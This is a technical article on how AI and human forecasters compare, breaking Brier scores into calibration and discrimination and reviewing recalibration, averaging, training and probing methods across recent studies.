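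| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Probability the bots typically gave to what happened, compared with the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The last result is too imprecise to establish a tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could be 6 points in either direction. Four of the ten Pros still outscored every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

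People and AI are also close together in other contests. In the Metaculus Cup, where anyone can compete on about fifty questions, a bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August, before the summer Cup had finished, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson's headline in December was that Pros beat bots. The remaining difference between people and AI is too small for these contests to measure, so the two claims conflict less than they seem to.

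### What the leaderboards can't show

ForecastBench scores a market question by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Both scores have the same uncertainty term, which cancels, leaving

$$\text{adjusted score} = (\text{CE}_{\text{forecaster}} - \text{CE}_{\text{market}}) - (\text{R}_{\text{forecaster}} - \text{R}_{\text{market}})$$

where CE is calibration error and R is resolution. The leaderboard gives only the total, but FRI publishes the individual forecasts, so analysts could calculate the components themselves.

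The index that the leaderboard now uses gives a perfect forecaster 100 and one who always says 50% about 50. For market questions the formula is

$$\text{index} = 100\,\bigl(1 - \sqrt{A + C}\bigr)$$

where $A$ is the adjusted score and $C$ is the market's average Brier score over all the questions so far. Because $C$ changes, the index isn't comparable between dates. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The questions had become harder for the market, which raised $C$.

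FutureEval's headline result is also a total, and one season has too few questions to split it reliably into calibration and discrimination. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring comparison, which included 63 yes-or-no questions. With that many questions, the perfectly calibrated forecaster from the earlier example, who used five different probabilities, would have an expected calibration error of about 0.013 by chance alone. That is as large as the calibration error of the best model in the next study, so chance could easily hide a real difference in calibration between Pros and bots.

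### A study that splits the score

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had enough questions to measure both calibration and discrimination in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. Their AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, such as whether Bulgaria would have at least eight of its new F-16 fighters by the end of the year. The answer was yes for about 29% of the questions.

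They separated research from forecasting. In October 2025, one model searched the web and collected evidence on each question. A second model then read this evidence and gave a probability without searching, so several models could forecast from identical evidence. The table gives the models' results for all the questions. The researchers call resolution "refinement".

| Forecasting model | Research model | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
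|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The uncertainty term is 0.207. In every row the three parts sum to within about 0.001 of the Brier score, so sorting the forecasts into ten bins introduced little error. With this many questions, chance should add less than 0.002 to the calibration errors.

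Most of each model's loss comes from limited discrimination. If Gemini 3 Pro had been perfectly calibrated, its score would have improved only from 0.134 to about 0.121, which is the part of the uncertainty that its forecasts did not resolve. Discrimination also accounts for most of the difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.045 better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, of which about 0.031 came from resolution and 0.013 from calibration.

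Forecasters can improve discrimination by interpreting evidence better, as well as by finding better evidence. The first three models all used GPT-5's research, yet their resolution ranged from 0.067 to 0.085, so they must have differed in how well they interpreted it. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but had lower resolution and a worse total. The table can't show how much the quality of the research mattered, because no model forecast the full set from two different models' research.

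Bosse and colleagues tested deeper research on a random sample of 500 questions. Agents split each question into three to five smaller ones, and GPT-5 researched and forecast those first. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it received this extra material. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, and resolution fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra research seems to have made the forecasts better calibrated but not more informative. However, with the ordinary research, the same two models had a calibration error of 0.026 on this sample and only 0.013 on the full set, which suggests that the Brier score's components vary considerably by chance over 500 questions.

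No human forecasters answered these questions, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have had better resolution. No one knows how much of the remaining 0.121 a perfect forecaster could have removed, either, since some events in December may have been unpredictable in October. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, think trained people are already close to the limit for geopolitical events and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. If they are right, resolution should stop rising at about the level of the best people, and further gains would have to come from calibration, which has little room left to improve.

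### Copying the market price

A forecaster who copies a market price gets the market's calibration and discrimination without contributing anything. Systems on ForecastBench's main leaderboard can easily do this because they are allowed to see the price of each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point on the rest. This copying is why GPT-4.5 led newer models on market questions in 2025.

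The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So both people and AI should be judged by how much information their forecasts add to the market price.

General-purpose models with simple prompts seem to forecast worse than the market price they are given. FRI ran its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. According to Dominus, the median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the models' accuracy came from the price, and their adjustments to it tended to make the forecasts worse.

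Dominus also tested all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with at least 50 resolved market questions, using data up to 11 August 2026. The full dataset has 423,396 forecasts. Dominus repeatedly resampled each forecaster's questions and recalculated the adjusted score to see how much it might vary by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

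The adjusted score compares forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts were due, whereas the price they were shown, which Dominus describes as the benchmark, was from ten days earlier. Where both prices are available, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Someone who copied the price they saw would therefore do 0.0076 worse than the benchmark and, with enough questions, would count as significantly worse than the market. This makes 442 too high a count of forecasters who made the price they were given less accurate. A fairer but rougher comparison, which makes no allowance for luck, comes from the published leaderboard, where 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the older price would have.

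Two forecasters came closest to beating the newer price. Cassi's system had a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035), though on only 57 questions. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's point of comparison. But FRI singled out Cassi because it was at the top of the leaderboard, and that ranking was based partly on the same forecasts, so its result may still be partly due to luck.

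Even a real advantage over market prices need not come from better information than traders have. If the prices are miscalibrated, a system could beat them by correcting that error.

### How much do models know that the market doesn't?

Vaticinus Research, whose members develop forecasting systems, measured discrimination beyond the price directly in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). Their method fits one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, and another that uses both the price and the model's forecast. The measure is how much the second formula improves the fit:

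$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{price and forecast}} - LL_{\text{price}}$$

$LL$ is the average log-likelihood, which is the log score with its sign reversed. The fitting sets each input's weight, so a model gets credit for separating events that the price doesn't separate, but little for repeating the price in a better calibrated form.

Like resolution, this measure tends to be too high on a short record. The average false gain is about $1/(2N)$ for $N$ questions, or 0.01 with 50 questions, so Vaticinus Research subtracted an estimate of it. After this correction, the models added only about 0.001 over 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. They did not improve between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 generations.

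In the one round with human forecasts, the superforecasters added about 0.09, which is large compared with the unaided person's total resolution of 0.046 on the log score in the 200-question example. This is the best evidence that people's advantage over ordinary models lay in discrimination. But it comes from 23 superforecasters who answered 56 different questions between them, and their errors may have been linked.

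This result is consistent with the rapid progress that Bastani and colleagues found, because models can keep getting closer to the market's accuracy while learning only what traders already know. On market questions without prices, models' Brier scores were improving by 0.036 a year.

It also doesn't settle how well the best current systems do. Vaticinus Research studied mainly general-purpose models that FRI ran with standard prompts. Systems from outside developers, which can do their own research, added somewhat more, but the evidence for this was fragile. Cassi's system is one of these, so its forecasts may contain information that the market's don't, even if those of general-purpose models do not.

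### Which errors keep coming back?

Researchers have described three kinds of miscalibration in language models: hedging towards 50%, overconfidence, and too many "yes" forecasts. The table gives an invented example of each. The last column shows the average forecast for a set of questions in which three quarters of the events have a real chance of 10% and the rest have a chance of 90%, so that 30% of them happen overall.

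| | Forecast when the real chance is 10% | Forecast when the real chance is 90% | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| Hedging | 26% | 74% | 38% |
| Overconfident | 3% | 97% | 27% |
| Too many "yes" forecasts | 20% | 95% | 39% |

All four forecasters discriminate equally well. When fewer than half of the events happen, the hedging and "yes" errors raise the average forecast by almost the same amount, so the average alone doesn't distinguish the two errors.

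The best-documented calibration problem is a bias toward forecasting "yes". The three older models that Spiro tested, including GPT-4o, had this bias, and so did the late-2025 models in the study by Bosse and colleagues. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Gaps of this size alone imply calibration errors of at least 0.006 to 0.016. The models' actual calibration errors ranged from 0.013 to 0.026, so this bias probably accounts for a large part of them.

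Hedging can't fully explain these averages. To raise the average from 29% to 42% by hedging alone, a calibrated model would have to move every forecast about 60% of the way towards 50%. At the levels of resolution in this study, that would produce a calibration error of at least 0.036, higher than any tested model's. So at least some of the models must have had a real tendency towards "yes".

One cause may be that models give announcements too much weight. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a government or other large institution says it will do something, it almost never does so within three months. Newer models may be better at this. FutureSearch reports that most of the wins it examined in a test of Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, were correctly skeptical forecasts on questions with a deadline. But a list of successes doesn't show whether the model's average forecast is still too high.

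The error goes the other way in at least one subject. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Pooling questions about government plans with questions about AI could therefore hide both errors.

The evidence of overconfidence is older and mostly comes from tasks other than forecasting. Vaticinus Research cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found language models systematically overconfident, and the small Qwen2.5 models discussed earlier were nearly always highly confident in their answers to questions of fact and mathematics. The late-2025 forecasters that Bosse and colleagues tested used the whole range of probabilities and did not concentrate on the extremes. Their probabilities could still have been too extreme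 for how well they discriminated, but nothing suggests that they were nearly always certain, as the older models were.

Hedging is harder to establish from total scores. On ForecastBench, models that were not given market prices scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, even though half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0 or 100%. A model could get such a score by staying near 50% or by often being confident and wrong. A reliability diagram could distinguish the two, because hedging puts the points for low forecasts below the diagonal and those for high forecasts above it, while overconfidence does the reverse.

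AI forecasters have become less likely to give probabilities that don't add up to 100%, according to de Neufville, who has worked with Preseen. Conditional questions have remained a problem for longer. About a year before Alexander's article, FRI found that models did significantly worse on these questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be *if* a particular party won the next election. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought that models were gradually improving at them but were still worse than the best superforecasters. FRI is preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

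## Which methods improve which component in AI forecasters?

Developers can correct hedging, overconfidence or a bias towards "yes" with a formula that adjusts each probability, but this improves only calibration. To improve discrimination, a method has to change the order of the forecasts, which requires information beyond the probabilities, such as new evidence or the text of the question.

### What recalibration can change

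The most common formula is Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999. It takes the log-odds of a forecast $p$, multiplies them by a slope $a$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)}}$$

Vodrahalli and colleagues used this formula to exaggerate their advice. A slope above 1 moves forecasts towards 0% or 100%, a slope below 1 moves them towards 50%, and the constant raises or lowers all of them.

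With a slope of 1.73 and a constant of zero, the formula raises the log-odds of a 60% forecast from 0.41 to 0.70, which is a probability of 67%. It raises an 80% forecast to 92%. With a slope of 0.37, it changes the over-extreme forecasts of 5% and 95% in the example with 200 questions to about 25% and 75%, which is how often those events happened.

A positive slope keeps the forecasts in the same order, so AUC stays the same. Resolution can change slightly, but only when forecasts move into a different bin.

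Isotonic regression, the method behind CORP, never reverses the order of two forecasts but can make them equal. In the example with eight forecasts, it raised AUC from 0.75 to 0.84 by turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties, but the gain may be due to overfitting.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved after the ones used for fitting. Platt scaling cut the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.104 to 0.034, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.038. Both methods also improved the calibration of three open models. Platt scaling left the AUCs of all four models unchanged to three decimal places, and isotonic regression changed them by at most 0.005.

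The corrections made calibration worse on a different set of questions. When Dai and colleagues applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Qwen3-32B's ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.148 with Platt scaling and to 0.141 with isotonic regression. The model's forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 80% of the time on the original questions but only 60% of the time on Kalshi's, so events given the same probability probably happened at a different rate there.

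### Why forecasters push averages towards 0 or 1

Averaging several forecasts can improve discrimination, but it tends to produce probabilities that are too close to the base rate. A calibrated forecaster who lacks some of the evidence stays fairly close to the base rate. If two forecasters have different evidence, a forecast based on all of it should usually be further from the base rate than either of theirs, but a simple average always falls between the two.

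A short calculation shows how large the error is. Suppose that $n$ forecasters are all calibrated, that their forecasts have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecast and outcome equals $\sigma^2$, so the covariance between the average forecast and the outcome is also $\sigma^2$. But the variance of the average is only $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. The best straight line for predicting the outcome from the average therefore has a slope of

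$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The slope is greater than 1 unless the forecasts are perfectly correlated. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, two forecasters make uncorrelated forecasts, so the slope is 2 and an average forecast of 25% becomes 0%. With ten forecasters, the slope is 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5 and only 1.1 if it is 0.9.

Forecasters therefore often *extremize* an average, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1. A common method multiplies the average log-odds by a number $d$ greater than 1:

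$$\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the average log-odds correspond to 71%, and a $d$ of 1.73 raises this to 82%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) show in *AIA Forecaster* that this adjustment is the same as averaging the log-odds and then applying Platt scaling with a slope of $d$. The adjustment therefore keeps any discrimination gained by averaging.

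Averaging can also improve calibration if the forecasts differ mainly by chance, as when one model answers the same question several times. Random scatter makes single answers too extreme, and averaging removes some of that scatter. In Dai and colleagues' tests, averaging three or ten answers improved both calibration and discrimination for all four models. Qwen3-32B's AUC rose from 0.661 to 0.700, and its ECE fell from 0.111 to 0.097. These models were already overconfident, so extremizing their averages would probably have made them worse.

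### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater described in November 2025, combines search, averaging and recalibration. Ten agents based on OpenAI's model o3 search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them, runs more searches to resolve them, and replaces the average of the ten probabilities with its own forecast if it is highly confident in the change. Finally, Platt scaling with a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) pushes the result towards 0 or 1.

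On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for superforecasters (p = 0.15). Alur and colleagues tested each part in a separate comparison on this benchmark, but didn't remove the parts one at a time from the finished system.

| | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten runs | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
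| Supervisor, compared with a simple average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

These are total scores, but the gain from Platt scaling must come entirely from calibration because the slope is positive. The size of the gain is slightly unclear because 0.1140 is the score of the simple average, while 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor. Platt scaling reduced calibration error by 0.0049 to 0.0064, depending on whether the supervisor contributed.

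Alur and colleagues took the slope of $\sqrt{3}$ from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden to avoid fitting it to the test questions. The best slope in hindsight was 2.27. Learning the correction from a different set of questions worked less well, scoring 0.1104 with Platt scaling and 0.1134 with isotonic regression.

They argue that the correction is necessary because models hedge, probably as a result of training on human feedback. In one example, o3's reasoning put a swimming record's chance of surviving any given week above 99%, but its forecast was 97%, to allow for unlikely events. Averaging may also contribute, since the system averages ten forecasts, and averaging calibrated forecasts can make the result too cautious. The best slope for the superforecasters' median forecasts was also well above 1, at 1.72.

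The benefits of search are harder to assign to a component. A second test used live prediction markets in August 2025, so the answers didn't exist yet. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. Since the uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, calibration error without search was at least 0.11, a typical gap of 33 percentage points. With search it was at most 0.10. Search therefore improved calibration on these questions, though the improvement could be large or very small, and it may also have improved discrimination. When Bosse and colleagues measured both components, deeper research improved calibration but not resolution.

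Some evidence also suggests that the system found information the market lacked. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111, but a weighted average of their forecasts, with a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. Part of that improvement could come from correcting the market's calibration. The questions also came from only 322 markets, each used at five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

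When researchers test forecasters on past events, search can make discrimination look better than it is by revealing later information. One search tool was supposed to return nothing from after July 2024 but returned a chess player's rating from December. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and removing every suspicious result changed the score by only 0.0002. Another model seemed to beat all the others, but 17% of its searches leaked, affecting 57% of its questions.

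The supervisor helped only when it could search. A version that just read the ten forecasts and combined them scored 0.1168, worse than the simple average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

### Training on a proper score

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured both components before and after training. They gave models the results of up to 16 biology experiments and asked for the probability that another experiment, whose result they hid, supported a hypothesis. One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included a decrease in the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and an increase in skin cancer cells.

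The 6,000 test questions came equally from three fields: the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and the links between genetic variants and traits. Half of the hypotheses in each field were supported. Igoe and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reward of one minus the squared error of its stated probability. They also used the log score to train a "classifier" version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text.

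| | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, untrained, after Platt scaling | 0.232 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, trained on the Brier score | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.77 |
| Classifier, trained on the log score | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5, after Platt scaling | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.75 |

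Training improved both components. The Brier reward lowered Qwen3's score by 0.140, of which 0.108 came from calibration and 0.033 from resolution. Platt scaling achieved nearly all of the calibration gain without training, so the main advantage of training was better discrimination. Training also used far more questions with known outcomes. Igoe and colleagues trained on 96,000, while each Platt correction used about 1,000. Their argument that recalibration can't replace training because it requires known outcomes therefore applies to training as well.

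Without training or recalibration, even Claude Opus 5 scored worse than always saying 50%. The models' probabilities were generally too low. This may have been partly reasonable, because only about 9% of the measurements in the original drug data were significant, and the standard prompt didn't mention that half of the test's hypotheses were true. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from learning the test's artificial base rate.

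Igoe and colleagues also tried telling models to start from a 50% chance. This improved calibration modestly but reduced discrimination. Adding a constant to the log-odds of every forecast would have kept the forecasts in the same order and left discrimination unchanged, so the instruction must also have changed how the models judged individual hypotheses.

The classifier was trained on two fields and tested on the third to see whether the benefits of training carry over to new fields.

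| Field left out of training | Calibration error, untrained → trained on the other two | Resolution, untrained → trained on the other two | Resolution after training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.128 → 0.021 | 0.015 → 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.085 → 0.035 | 0.049 → 0.049 | 0.086 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.116 → 0.055 | 0.012 → 0.005 | 0.105 |

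Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration carried over, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution did. The model had learned to scale its probabilities better, but not to judge evidence in an unfamiliar field. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the calibration result may be too optimistic, because every field had the same 50% base rate. A model that had only learned to center its forecasts on 50% would look better calibrated in all three.

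Training can also improve both components in ordinary forecasting, but the evidence on new questions is mixed. Dai and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to forecast, and both had better calibration and discrimination than the models they started from. On the Kalshi questions, OpenForecaster-8B still did better than its starting model on both components (an AUC of 0.632 against 0.609, and an ECE of 0.093 against 0.116), but Future-as-a-label-32B did worse than its starting model on both. The choice of training reward may also matter, and the next section compares five rewards.

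### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model's internal activations can provide better-calibrated probabilities than the ones it writes down. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to forecast. The model answered questions such as where a court hearing would take place, and gave its confidence in each answer. When it gave a confidence of 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

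The researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether each answer would be right. On 3,020 test answers, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe improved calibration but not discrimination.

This comparison favors the probe, because the probe was trained on thousands of outcomes and the stated confidence was not recalibrated. Platt scaling the stated confidence on the same outcomes might have worked just as well. Sarfati and colleagues included recalibrated confidence in a separate test on competition mathematics. For a model specially trained for calibration, the recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe had the highest AUC (0.929, against 0.865 for the best alternative).

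Probes also improved calibration in two general-purpose models on the forecasting questions. ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054 in GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 in GLM-4.5-Air. AUC rose by about 0.10 and 0.09, respectively. Sarfati and colleagues then excluded cases in which the model's reasoning had revealed its answer or confidence. The improvement in AUC remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air (0.110, 95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) but not for GLM-4.7-Flash (0.055, 95% interval −0.006 to 0.111).

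In the 8-billion-parameter model, probes reached an AUC of about 0.76 before the model had started to reason. It had not yet written an answer, so the probes must have been distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, as Bulut's probe did.

### Calibrators that read the question

Platt scaling maps every forecast of 30% to the same adjusted probability. A calibrator that also uses the question's text can lower one 30% forecast and raise another, so it can improve discrimination. For example, it might learn to lower forecasts that a government will carry out a plan by its deadline.

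Dai and colleagues built such a calibrator from a small language model with 1 billion parameters. It takes a question and another model's forecast as input and produces a range of possible probabilities, whose average becomes the new forecast. They trained one version on outcomes alone and another on both outcomes and human forecasts. The human forecasts help it learn how wide the range should be, because they show whether people agree on a forecast of 60% or are divided, which a single outcome can't show. The table gives the AUCs on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions.

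| Original forecaster | One forecast | Average of 3 or 10 forecasts | Calibrator trained on outcomes | Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.723 | 0.736 | 0.732 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.671 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.661 | 0.700 | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.673 |

The calibrator improved discrimination for every model, and most of the gain came without the human forecasts. Adding them raised AUC by another 0.002 to 0.011, which is not much larger than the variation between training runs. The human forecasts slightly improved calibration, measured by ECE, for Claude and Llama but slightly worsened it for the two Qwen models. For Qwen3-32B, averaging ten forecasts improved discrimination more than either version of the calibrator did.

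On the new Kalshi questions, the calibrator reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.059, whereas Platt scaling raised it. The calibrator also increased AUC from 0.651 to 0.658.

In *CHAIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent miscalibration while a system is still weighing evidence. If several chains of reasoning rely largely on the same links, their method counts only the strongest chain, so that repetition doesn't inflate the forecast. They report that it improves ECE, the Brier score and accuracy, but don't measure AUC or resolution.

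### Deliberation between models

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether models forecast better after reading each other's reasoning. Groups of three models answered 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament, saw all three forecasts with the reasons for them, and then answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. The models in a group either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it.

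| | Log score before | Log score after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation seems to have helped groups of different models by about 4%, though the evidence is weak. A strict correction for the four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. Copies of the same model did slightly worse after deliberating, perhaps because they shared errors.

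Schneider and Schramm also compared calibration curves by eye and found no consistent change. They didn't report AUC or resolution, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from discrimination or from a change in calibration too small to see in the curves. The background information hadn't made the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate, so the models may have had little useful information to exchange.

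### The methods compared

| Method | Effect on calibration | Effect on discrimination | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Better on similar questions, sometimes worse on new kinds | AUC unchanged | Certain for AUC, strong for calibration |
| Isotonic regression | Better on similar questions, sometimes worse on new kinds | Almost unchanged, apart from ties | Strong |
| Averaging repeated answers from one model | Slightly better when the model is overconfident | Better | Moderate: four models in one study |
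| Averaging calibrated forecasters with different evidence | Worse, because the average is too cautious | Often better | Mathematical for calibration |
| Extremizing an average | Better if the average is too cautious | AUC unchanged | Certain for AUC, moderate for calibration |
| Search | Better in one small live test | Not measured in the AIA Forecaster | Strong for total scores, weak for the components |
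| Supervisor that can search | Not measured | Not measured | Weak: a small gain in total score on one benchmark |
| Telling a model the base rate | Slightly better | Worse | Weak: one study |
| Training on a proper score | Much better, and partly carries over to new fields | Better, but didn't carry over to new fields in biology | Strong within a field, moderate across fields |
| Internal probes | Better than stated confidence | Unchanged in one model, clearly better in another, unclear in a third | Moderate, but with no comparison to recalibrated confidence in forecasting |
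| Calibrator that reads the question | Better, including on a new platform | Slightly better | Moderate: several models in one study |
| Deliberation between different models | No visible change | Not measured | Weak: 202 questions |

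## When training improves forecasts, is the gain in bias, information or noise?

A forecaster can discriminate poorly either because they lack relevant evidence or because they have it but add random error, for example by reacting to irrelevant news. Resolution is low in both cases, so a gain in resolution after training doesn't show whether the forecaster has more relevant evidence or adds less random error.

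*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. One forecaster sees only the first toss, and says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Another sees the first toss and an unrelated one, mistakes them for the two that count, and says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

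| | Sees the first toss | Sees the first toss and an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.083 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Both forecasters have the same relevant evidence, but the unrelated toss makes the second forecaster worse at both calibration and discrimination. Averaging can repair this. Suppose many forecasters each see the first toss and a different unrelated toss. If the first toss is heads, about half of them say 100% and half say 0%, so their average is 50%. If it is tails, they all say 0%. The average therefore matches the forecast of someone who saw only the first toss. But averaging can't reveal the second toss, which none of them saw.

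### The bias-information-noise model

Satopää and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical model. They assume that each event depends on a hidden variable $Z^*$, which represents the sum of everything that makes the event more or less likely. The event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. $Z^*$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean $\mu^*$ sets the base rate.

The forecaster doesn't see $Z^*$ but has an imperfect signal of it, $Z$, which is also normally distributed. Three parameters describe the signal:

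- Bias, $\mu$, is the difference between the average signal and the average of $Z^*$. A positive bias makes forecasts too high.
- Information, $\gamma$, is the covariance between $Z$ and $Z^*$. It runs from 0 (knowing nothing beyond the base rate) to 1 (knowing everything).
- Noise, $\delta$, is the rest of the signal's variance, which has nothing to do with the outcome. It runs from 0 upwards without limit.

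The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. They therefore think that $Z^*$ is centered on their signal, with a variance of $1-\gamma$ for what they don't know. The probability they state is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

The table shows what each parameter does when half of the events happen. It starts with an unbiased, noise-free forecaster and changes one parameter at a time.

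| | Starting point | Biased | Noisy | Less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Information | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.210 | 0.232 | 0.210 |

Bias harms only calibration. When the biased forecaster says 50%, the event happens 24% of the time. Losing information harms only discrimination, because a less informed forecaster without noise stays closer to the base rate and remains calibrated. Noise harms both. It makes forecasts too extreme, so events the noisy forecaster puts at 90% happen only 70% of the time, and those at 10% happen 30% of the time.

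The three parameters therefore don't correspond one to one with Murphy's components. Calibration error combines bias with some of the effects of noise, and resolution reflects both information and noise. For a given base rate, discrimination depends only on

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma+\delta}$$

which is the squared correlation between the signal and the hidden variable. It is 0.25 for both the noisy and the less informed forecaster, so their AUCs are equal.

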